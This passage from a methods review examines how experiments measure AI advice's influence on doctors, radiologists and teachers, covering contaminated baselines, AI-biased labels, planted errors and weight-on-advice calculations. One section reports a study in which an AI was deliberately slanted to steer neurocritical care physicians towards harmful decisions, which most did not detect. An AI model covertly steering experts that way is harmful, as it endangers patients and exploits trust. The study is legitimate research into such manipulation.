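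measured effect = true effect × (share of AI group who got advice − share of control group who got advice)

If the true effect is 20 points, but only 80% of the AI group look at the advice and 30% of the comparison group get AI advice elsewhere, the measured effect is 20 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 10 points. Researchers who know both shares can recover the true effect by dividing the measured effect by the difference between them. But this correction works only if the outside advice resembles the study's advice and the people who sought it respond to it like everyone else. An expert who consults a chatbot only on the hardest cases may be influenced much more by it than the average participant. It is safer to prevent private use with supervised sessions or locked-down computers, and to ask participants about it afterwards in a way that makes it easy to admit.

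Clients can also bring AI advice to experts who did not look for it. For a month in 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues offered randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, a chatbot to consult before their appointments (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). The chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

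The doctors' decisions shifted in the same directions. Nearly nine in ten visits at the hospital ended with a prescription, and offering patients the chatbot reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. It also raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Patients with access to the chatbot used it before only 17.1% of their visits. If the offer made no difference to the other visits, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27 points. This is the same dilution formula as before, but here the effect was diluted by patients in the treated group who didn't use the chatbot.

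Nobody had told the doctors about the experiment. Most of them probably learned about the chatbot from their patients, since 81% of surveyed users said they had mentioned it during the appointment. A researcher who treated these doctors' prescriptions as a baseline free of AI influence would have been wrong, even though the hospital had not given them any AI.

The experiment is stronger evidence that AI influenced the doctors' decisions than that it influenced their medical opinions. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own knowledge and were largely absent among those who stressed their authority. This suggests that many doctors were accommodating patients who had become wary of medicines and keen on tests. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered a field experiment for 2026 that may help to separate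 influence on decisions from influence on opinions, because the patients who bring AI diagnoses to doctors are played by people who can all make the same requests.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot changed how doctors treated patients who had no access to it. They had randomly assigned a third of the 179 doctors to see only patients without access. These doctors treated their patients similarly to how the other doctors treated patients without access. The overall difference between the two groups of doctors also disappeared when the experiment ended. The chatbot seems to have affected only the treatment of patients who had access to it, so a doctor's other patients could still serve as a baseline.

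That reassurance applies to doctors who seldom see patients who have used the chatbot. Among the doctors whose patients could have access, patients were offered the chatbot for only half of the visits and used it before about a sixth of those, so these doctors saw a chatbot user in roughly one visit in 12. A doctor whose patients nearly all arrive with AI advice might well start to practise differently.

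After the experiment, the researchers asked the doctors what share of their patients had used AI. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot guessed 25.2% on average, and the control group doctors guessed 16.2%. The nine-point gap is close to the true difference in chatbot use. The 16.2% may simply be a poor guess, but if some of it reflects patients' use of other AI tools, even the control group doctors were exposed to AI through their patients. The researchers had expected little background use because the patients were mostly rural and had little experience with digital technology. It would be much harder to find a control group like this one in a large city.

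### When earlier use has changed the expert

Even with the AI switched off, an expert may not judge as she would have if she had never used it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to spot polyps. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

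In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of their colonoscopies without AI and 25.3% of those with it.

The AI's apparent effect depends on which unaided figure is the baseline. Detection with the AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in colonoscopies from before the AI arrived. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, although the fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is. But a hospital that used only the later baseline would conclude that the AI was helping, when its doctors might have found more adenomas before they had it.

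Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of colonoscopy AI may have exaggerated its benefits for this reason. A review of 44 such trials, cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If unaided detection had fallen by six points in every trial, as it did in Poland, most of that eight-point gap would reflect the fall in unaided detection rather than a benefit from AI. But Zhou points out that the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each control group had been using AI.

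The Polish study is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which Zhou notes can strongly affect how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

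Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of what happens to clinicians' skill when AI is taken away. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results reassuring. Doctors could plausibly learn from an AI that keeps pointing out polyps they would have missed. But either learning or a loss of skill would change the baseline, so a doctor's unaided work would no longer show how she would have performed if she had never used the AI.

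The right baseline for unaided judgement depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors would cope if the AI failed should test them without it now, so that the results reflect any skill they have lost or gained. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI needs to know how doctors perform when they have never used it. It should record their unaided work before the system arrives, or introduce the system in some departments later than others and compare them. Once everyone is using the AI, this second baseline is very hard to recover. Experts who still avoid AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as working in smaller hospitals or having fewer difficult cases.

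### When the AI has influenced the reference answers

Researchers can't look up the answers to many of the questions that experts judge, so they ask other experts (labellers) to decide what is correct. If the labellers see the AI's answers first, they will record some of its mistakes as correct.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers on 100 scans and gets 80 right. The labellers see its answers, adopt 8 of its 20 errors (40%) and label everything else correctly. Measured against their labels, the AI scores 88%, and only 12 of its 20 errors are recorded as wrong.

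This lowers the scores of people who disagreed with the AI. Suppose a radiologist working alone gets 85 of the 100 scans right, including six of the eight with corrupted labels. She loses those six points and gains two for the scans on which she made the same mistake as the AI, so her score falls to 81. The study then reports that she was seven points less accurate than the AI, when she was actually five points more accurate.

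The corrupted labels also distort measures of influence, because the AI's most convincing mistakes are the ones labellers are most likely to adopt. Suppose another radiologist was initially right on ten of the 20 scans that the AI got wrong, and kept seven of those answers after seeing its advice, so her true retention rate is 70%. If four of the ten scans have corrupted labels, including all three on which she switched to the AI's answer, only the other six count towards her measured retention rate. She kept her answer on all six, so that rate is 100%. The three mistakes she copied from the AI are counted as corrections, and the one corrupted scan on which she kept her answer is counted as a rejection of good advice.

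AI predictions can influence labels without anyone intending it. Labelling is slow, and an obvious way to speed it up is to fill in the AI's answers and have experts correct them. Fogliato and colleagues studied an AI that Mars had already used to help radiologists label new training data. In their experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start were more likely to report the flagged findings than those who saw them later, even when the AI was wrong. Labels made by correcting the AI's answers would probably lean towards the AI too. A later model trained on them could learn the earlier model's mistakes, and would score well for repeating them if it were tested on similar labels.

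The 40% adoption rate is an assumption, but it is close to the share of faulty drafts that the primary care doctors sent unedited when they reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Labellers may be more careful than busy doctors because checking is their whole task, or less careful because no patient is waiting for the answer.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) lists what studies of diagnostic AI should report. The list was developed with more than 240 people. Under one item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, studies should report whether the people who set the reference answers could see the results of the test under study, which here means the AI's predictions. Another item covers who labelled the data, how experienced they were,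 and whether they did it during ordinary clinical work or afterwards. The item about seeing the results appears in the same words in the 2015 checklist published by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research.

A study can satisfy these items by reporting that its labellers saw everything. The checklist helps readers spot weak reference answers, but it does not improve those answers.

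The FDA goes further in one respect by recommending that the clinicians who set the reference answers not also be readers in the study, so that no one is scored against her own answers. It also recommends that companies report how many clinicians set the answers, what instructions and clinical information they had, and how disagreements were settled. But the section on reference answers contains no explicit rule against showing these clinicians the AI's output. A company could therefore use separate clinicians, as recommended, and still get labels that the AI has influenced. The guidance is not binding, and it covers only software that marks possible abnormalities for a clinician to check.

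Laboratory tests and biopsies can avoid the problem, because a pathologist can examine tissue without knowing what the AI predicted from the scan. Even then, the AI may influence which patients have a biopsy. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and an AI flags 80 of them. Doctors send those 80 for a biopsy, along with 10 of the 20 that the AI missed. The study then has 90 confirmed cancers, 80 of which the AI flagged, so the AI appears to detect 89% of cancers when it actually detects 80%. The FDA calls this verification bias. Following up the patients who did not have a biopsy would reveal some of the missing cancers, but this can take years.

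### How many independent experts a panel is worth

When there is no biopsy or other outside test, researchers often use a panel of experts so that one person's mistakes don't decide the answer. This works better when the members make different mistakes.

Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity. Their errors have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

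σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m fully independent experts, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five experts with a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 5/1.8, or about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.6, it gives 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The formula is only a rough guide for panels that vote yes or no, but they have the same problem, since experts who share mistakes can form a majority for the wrong answer.

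Experts' errors correlate even without AI, and showing them all the same AI prediction adds another shared source of error. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among their radiologists on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.55 among those who saw the AI's answer from the start and 0.49 among those who gave their own answer first. These figures are not values of ρ, because experts also agree when they are all right. But they show that a panel can agree more just because its members saw the AI's answer earlier. Someone who looked only at the agreement score might mistake the increase for better labels.

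AI influence is also worse than the formula alone suggests, because it pushes the panel's errors towards the answers that the researchers want to check. If five labellers see the AI's answers for the 20 scans it gets wrong, and each independently has a 40% chance of adopting any given error, a majority vote adopts it 32% of the time. The AI's score falls only from 88% with a single labeller to about 86%, still well above its true accuracy of 80%. If the labellers had worked without the AI and each had a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the majority would have made it less than 1% of the time.

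Even 32% is an optimistic estimate, because some AI errors are more convincing than others. If every labeller would adopt the same eight of the 20 errors and reject the other 12, the majority would also adopt those eight, or 40%, so the panel would be no better than one labeller.

Adding members to a panel is a poor way to reduce the effect of shared errors. If members' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, which is five at a correlation of 0.2 and only 1.7 at 0.6. Three experts at a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent ones, more than a panel of any size at 0.6. Rather than enlarge the panel, researchers will usually do better to hide the AI's answers, have members record their labels before discussing them, and recruit people who trained in different places.

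## Choosing the AI advice that the experts see

Researchers also have to decide what AI advice to show the experts. The same experts can look careful or gullible depending on how often the advice is wrong, how easy its mistakes are to spot and how it is worded.

### How often the advice should be wrong

A study should show experts both right and wrong AI advice, because an expert who rejects wrong advice may be competent or just overconfident, and one who follows right advice may have checked it or just copied it. The study should report results for the two kinds separately, since their effects can differ a lot. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did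 not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, g the accuracy gained when the advice is right, and l the accuracy lost when it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

(1 − q)g − ql

Suppose right advice adds 10 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 20. If 10% of the advice in a study is wrong, the experts gain 7 points overall. If half of it is wrong, they lose 5. Researchers would recommend the AI after the first study and reject it after the second, although the experts reacted to each kind of advice the same way in both.

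Reporting g and l separately solves this problem only if they don't depend on q, and they probably do. An expert who catches three mistakes in the first ten cases will check the rest more carefully. In the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people gave advice less weight when half of it was badly wrong.

A realistic share of wrong advice produces very little data, which gives researchers a reason to use more. Suppose each expert judges 20 cases and the AI is wrong on two of them. If each expert would have been right on one of those two, 50 experts provide only 50 chances to see whether an expert keeps a right answer against wrong advice. Making half of the advice wrong would provide 250 chances at the same rate, but the experts would then be working with an AI that deserves little trust.

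A better solution is to recruit more experts and vary which cases come with wrong advice from expert to expert. If a tenth of the experts see wrong advice on each case and the rest see right advice, researchers can compare the two groups' answers to the same case, and any difference can't be due to the AI's mistakes falling on harder cases.

### A run of correct answers beforehand

Experts also respond to the order of the advice. An expert who starts with no idea how accurate an AI is, and then sees it get n answers right in a row, can reasonably use Laplace's rule to estimate its accuracy at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten right answers, that is 11/12, or about 92%. If 30% of the later answers are wrong, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the expert will trust the AI too much, but only because the researchers gave her a misleading sample.

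An opening run like this probably makes experts look more susceptible. That is fair if the experiment represents a system that has worked well for months and then starts to fail, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, but less fair if it is meant to show how doctors will treat an unfamiliar tool in its first week. A long run of advice can also have the opposite effect, since the self-described experts in the abstention experiment accepted less advice as time went on.

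### Planted mistakes and natural ones

Researchers can write the wrong advice themselves or use mistakes that an AI has made. Qazi and colleagues wrote their own for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six written cases, and the physicians could consult GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Half of the physicians had access to accurate suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions.

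*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited as evidence a test of her muscles' electrical activity that the physicians had never seen.

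An attentive physician had two ways to catch this mistake, because the diagnosis didn't fit the blood test and the supporting evidence wasn't in the file. A subtler mistake would have offered fewer clues, so researchers' choice of mistake partly determines how susceptible their experts appear. In *EduPanel*, for example, the teaching experts missed many more of the smaller planted errors than of the largest.

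Natural mistakes avoid this problem, at least for conclusions about the AI that made them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a model that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used complex cases so that the 228 physicians in the experiment would see advice where the model was weaker. Each physician decided how to support the patient's circulation in four to six cases, with AI advice on all but one. That case, which the researchers chose at random, showed how physicians decided without AI.

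Five sepsis experts scored the quality of every possible decision before the study began. This works well for questions with several acceptable answers, because advice can be slightly worse than the best option without being wrong. But a study made up of a model's hardest cases can't show how much physicians would gain or lose from using the model in routine practice.

The AI's mistakes can also follow a pattern. Bihorac cites a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI's predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. In principle, a consistent bias gives experts more chances to notice that something is wrong, but every mistake also pushes them in the same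 direction.

### What the trial of AI-trained physicians measured

All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Those given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Flawed advice therefore lowered scores even among trained physicians. The training may have reduced this effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

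The effect of reading a wrong suggestion was probably much larger than 14 points. Only half of the suggestions in the flawed group were wrong, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. If physicians read 70% of the wrong suggestions and the six cases counted equally, the effect of reading a wrong suggestion instead of a correct one was about 14 / (0.5 × 0.7), or 40 points. This estimate is rough because physicians who noticed one error may have become suspicious of the correct suggestions too.

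The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states that the trial aims to measure automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A mistaken colleague or a misprinted textbook might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. If so, the trial shows that wrong advice harms diagnosis, which was not in doubt, but doesn't show that wrong advice from an AI is more harmful than wrong advice from other sources.

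The objection is right about what the trial can prove. To answer it, researchers would need another group of physicians who saw identical wrong suggestions but believed that a person had written them. A group with no advice would also help.

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 85% with correct advice from any source. With wrong advice, they diagnose 50% correctly if it is labelled as an AI's and 55% if it is labelled as a colleague's. Comparing correct with wrong AI advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, gives an effect of 35 percentage points. Comparing wrong AI advice with no advice gives 20, and comparing the two labels gives 5. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures the extra influence of believing that the advice came from an AI.

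Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes should care most about the 20, because those errors will reach patients even if a colleague would have misled her almost as badly. The 5 matters to someone deciding whether to hide that advice came from an AI, or whether research on human advice also applies to AI advice.

### Experiments that changed only the label

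The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had such a control. The advice without the AI label appeared to come from a fellow radiologist, as Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* explains. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but the label did not affect their accuracy. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy under either label, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect.

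Evidence from the general public is similar. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans and found that they did not make the messages less persuasive. In both experiments, people seem to have responded mainly to the content.

However, the label did matter among teachers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. Some believed an AI had given the score, and others believed a colleague had. The score was always wrong, because some teachers reviewed work that deserved an 8 and others reviewed work that deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

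In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), a checklist beside the work showed which parts of the answer were correct, so the teachers could find the right grade fairly easily. Even so, when the score they saw was too harsh, their final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they believed the score came from an AI. When the score was too lenient, this belief made no significant difference.

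The 22% is a relative figure. If teachers who saw a colleague's harsh 5 ended up one point away from the correct grade on average, those who saw an AI's harsh 5 ended up 1.22 points away. An extra fifth of a point might change few students' results on one assignment, but a school that used the AI for every assignment would repeat the error many times.

The teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading, so liking AI does not explain why they deferred to it. Yet those who saw a harsh AI score credited the AI with more ability and responsibility, and these two ratings statistically account for more than half of the label's effect. The researchers suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of rigour. This is plausible, but the ratings can't prove it, because a teacher who let a harsh grade stand may have rated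 the AI more highly to justify her decision.

The effect was strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who were confident with technology, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. A school might well choose these teachers to supervise an AI. But the experiment included only wrong scores, so it can't show whether these teachers would also have been quicker to accept a harsh AI score that was right.

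### Why doctors treated both sources alike

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a trial in internal medicine that found no such difference. Medical faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human.

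The two results conflict less than they seem to. The teachers also treated both sources alike when the score was too lenient, so a grading study that used only lenient errors would have matched the medical trial's result. Perhaps consultation advice seldom has the quality that made the harsh AI score persuasive, since a choice between two drugs has no obvious harsh side.

The comparisons also involved different kinds of human adviser. A teacher's colleague is an equal, but a physician usually consults a specialist because the specialist knows more, so she has good reason to follow the advice. If she follows an AI just as often, she is giving it a specialist's authority. Equal treatment of an AI and a specialist may therefore show more deference to AI than the gap among the teachers does.

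The quality of the advice matters too. If most of the consultation advice was sound, physicians could adopt it on its merits, and the label would have had little effect. The label can have more effect when the advice is doubtful, because physicians then have to decide how far to trust it.

"Nearly identical" also means different things in studies of different sizes. Suppose a trial has 50 doctors in each group, each doctor makes one decision, and 60% adopt the advice. Even if the label had no effect, chance could produce a measured gap of up to 19 percentage points, so a trial of that size could miss a substantial effect. With more than 1,300 teachers, Goulas and colleagues could detect much smaller effects.

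A study can also compare AI advice with a diagnostic test instead of a person's advice. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made decisions before and after seeing a diagnostic result. Some believed the result was an AI's prediction, while others believed it came from a dipstick, the paper strip that doctors commonly use to test urine. The stated accuracy was the same for both.

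This removes any reluctance to overrule a colleague and keeps doctors from guessing that one source is more accurate, but it can't make the two sources equally familiar. A physician who has used hundreds of dipsticks knows when they tend to mislead, so she may treat the two results differently even though she accepts that they are equally accurate.

### Advice slanted towards harm

Most studies use advice that is wrong by accident, or appears to be. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, studied advice slanted on purpose. They asked 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries to make a series of decisions about real, anonymised patients in their field, which is intensive care for conditions such as brain injury. Each physician used the same AI model in two conditions, without knowing that they differed.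 The model favoured harmful choices in one condition and correct choices in the other.

Physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time with the harmful slant, compared with 2% with the helpful one. The share of correct decisions was 25% with the harmful slant and 83% with the helpful one. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful slant, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting that it was systematically steering them. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from the harmful slant.

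The 2% rate of harmful decisions comes from a condition in which the AI was helping these physicians. Working unaided, they would probably have made more harmful decisions, so the harm compared with having no AI was probably smaller than the 47-point difference suggests. The study also didn't include a human adviser with the same slant, and a trusted colleague who set out to mislead the physicians might have misled them just as effectively.

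Some physicians seem to have resisted the harmful slant more than others. The study included 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician. If half of these came with the harmful slant, and every physician had a 49% chance of making a harmful choice on each of that half, about 97% of physicians would have made at least one. Only 84% did. The other 16% may have been more sceptical, or the harmful option may have been easier to reject in their cases.

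For conversations with an AI, this experiment is the best evidence against the strong form of the assumption, because the participants were specialists judging cases in their own field. It is a poor guide to how often an ordinary system would mislead them, because the AI in the experiment consistently argued for the worst option, while an ordinary system's mistakes are scattered.

### Confidence, format and length

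Two AI systems can give the same diagnosis in very different ways, and experts may follow one more than the other. An experiment should therefore present advice as the real system would, or deliberately vary the presentation.

Confidence is the easiest feature of AI advice for researchers to get wrong. Suppose an AI marks the answers it is more sure of green and the others red, and is right on 95% of the green answers and 60% of the red. An expert who checks the red answers more carefully is using the colours sensibly. If researchers plant errors evenly among green and red answers, the colours no longer show which answers are more reliable, and the same expert looks gullible because she checks the green ones less carefully. If they remove the colours, she loses information that she would have at work.

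A later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences tests whether such signals can reduce automation bias. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes combining a statement of the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians get both, the trial can show whether the combination works but not which part is responsible.

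The best evidence on format comes from Spitzer and colleagues' study of 101 radiologists. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. It gives ranges because the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format of GPT-4's answer | Average length | Matched when GPT-4 was right | Matched when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 63 words | 81–90% | 25–31% |
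| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 209 words | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation matched GPT-4's mistakes about as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses matched its mistakes more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list creates an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth option. However, the mistakes in GPT-4's lists may simply have been more tempting.

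The researchers attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' ability to check it, but their own figures give some reason for doubt. If radiologists were checking the reasoning, they should have accepted right diagnoses less often when the explanation was faulty. Instead, they accepted 94% of right diagnoses with a faulty explanation and 90.8% of those with a correct one. The cases differed, so this isn't decisive, but it suggests that many radiologists were judging the diagnosis and paying less attention to the explanation.

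Another analysis kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format. On these cases, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with it, about 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. Accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of these cases, so the analysis can't show which format best protects radiologists from its mistakes.

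The length of the AI's answers does not explain the results in the table. The lists and the step-by-step answers were about equally long, but radiologists matched the lists' mistakes at least twice as often. The single diagnoses were a third as long as the step-by-step answers, but radiologists matched the mistakes in both about equally often. Still, a proper test of length would show people a short and a long version of the same argument, and nobody in this experiment saw both. Statistically adjusting for length is a weak substitute when each format has its own typical length.

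Radiologists found all of the formats about equally helpful, so asking experts which format they prefer is unlikely to show which one leads them to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### A checklist for choosing the advice

- Include both right and wrong advice, and plan from the start to report the results separately.
- Keep the share of wrong advice close to the real system's error rate. If that leaves too few wrong cases, recruit more experts before raising the share.
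- Use the AI's own mistakes for a conclusion about that AI. Plant mistakes when the same case needs to appear with both right and wrong advice, and have experts outside the study rate how easy each one is to spot.
- Include mistakes in both directions, such as missed diseases and false alarms, or harsh and lenient grades. An effect may appear in only one of them.
- Give experts the experience of the AI that they would have at work. If that means an opening run of right answers, report how long it was, and randomise the order of the cases after it.
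- Have some experts judge cases without advice. Add a group that sees the same advice under a human label if the study will claim that AI has a special influence, and choose a human whom the experts would realistically consult.
- Copy the real system's wording, length and display of confidence. To test one of these, change it and leave the diagnosis and the argument alone.
- If consulting the AI is optional, record who consulted it and on which cases.
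- Tell the experts afterwards which advice was wrong. A doctor who leaves believing a planted error may act on it with a real patient.

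## Calculating how far the AI moved the experts

Researchers calculate the AI's influence from the experts' initial answers, the AI's advice and the experts' final answers. The common measures can give quite different results from the same data, and each misses some kinds of influence. Which measure to use depends first on whether the experts give a number or choose from a list.

### Weight on advice

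For numerical answers, the standard measure is

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The radiologist who moved from 40% to 60% after seeing an AI prediction of 80% has a weight of 0.5, because she moved half the distance to the prediction. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the model's can follow either a large change or a small one. With the same AI prediction, a radiologist who ends at 78% has a weight of 0.95 if she started at 40%, but 0.33 if she started at 77%.

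The weight also suggests how accurate she thinks the AI is. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a person who averages her answer with the AI's and gives the AI's a weight of w acts as if the AI's answer were w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own, where precision is 1 divided by the squared typical error. A weight of 0.5 implies that she considers the two equally accurate, while 0.8 implies that she considers the AI four times as precise, with half her typical error. Researchers can compare this belief with the AI's actual record, but the inference fails if she suspects that she and the AI make the same mistakes.

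The formula is undefined when the initial judgement equals the advice, because it divides by zero. When the two are close, a small change in the final judgement changes the weight a lot. Suppose the radiologist's initial judgement is 40% and the AI predicts 42%. If she settles on 45%, her weight is 2.5, and if she settles on 38%, it is −1. Both weights suggest an extreme reaction, although she has changed her mind by only a few points. If her weight was 0.2 in each of nine other cases, adding the 2.5 raises her average to 0.43.

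Researchers often count weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can push the average towards the middle. For example, if half of an expert's weights are −1 and half are 1, her average is 0 before this correction and 0.5 after it.

Another version divides the distance moved by the sum of the distance moved and the distance that remains. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the expert moved towards the advice or away from it. If an expert starts at 40, sees advice of 50 and moves to 30, she scores 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33, the same as someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice. The score can also be positive when the AI has no influence. Suppose she ignores the AI, but her second reading of the image is 35 or 45 equally often. She scores 0.25 when it is 35 and 0.5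 when it is 45, for an average of about 0.38. The ordinary formula gives −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average to zero.

It is often safer to add up the distances before dividing, because one tiny disagreement then can't make the result unstable, although large disagreements dominate it. Suppose an expert disagrees with the AI by 2 points in one case and moves all the way to its prediction, then disagrees by 40 points in another and doesn't move. Her average weight on advice is 0.5, but her total distance from the AI has fallen only from 42 points to 40, or about 5%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the reduction this way for their radiologists and found that it was 18.3%.

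### Estimating the weight by regression

A regression can estimate the weight from many cases by finding the combination of initial judgement and AI prediction that best predicts the final judgement. Rosbach and colleagues used this method with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI prediction in view. The regression gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions 0.44.

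The researchers note that such weights are hard to interpret when the expert and the AI rely on the same information, because their estimates rise and fall together. The two-week gap creates a further problem. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the expert's two readings and the AI's prediction each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. Even if she never looks at the AI's prediction, the regression will give it a weight of 0.44. The prediction helps to forecast her second reading only because both are close to the truth.

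The result matches the published figure by coincidence, and the example is extreme. Real experts tend to repeat their own mistakes, which would raise the weight on the first reading and lower the weight on the AI's prediction. But some of the published 0.44 probably doesn't reflect the AI's influence. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed to have the experts read some images twice without AI.

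### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

When experts choose from a list, researchers usually can't measure how far an answer moved, so they count the answers that changed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They could then keep or change their answer. The table shows all 736 decisions.

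| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

The physicians were right at first in 498 + 23 = 521 decisions, or 70.8%, and right at the end in 498 + 110 = 608, or 82.6%. This is a large improvement, but we can't tell how they responded to good and bad advice without also knowing when the AI was right.

The physicians first got 215 decisions wrong, and the AI was right on 171 of them. They switched to its answer in 110 of those 171, so their adoption rate for correct advice was 64.3%. They first got 521 decisions right, and the AI was wrong on 48 of them. They kept their answer in 31 of those 48, so their retention rate against wrong advice was 64.6%. The second rate is much less certain because it is based on fewer decisions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%, compared with 57% to 71% for the first.

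When the AI disagreed with physicians who were right, they changed 17 of 48 right answers to wrong ones, or 35%. The harm looks much smaller when measured against all 521 right answers, of which they changed 23, or 4%. But that total includes 473 decisions in which the AI agreed with them, so they had no wrong advice to resist.

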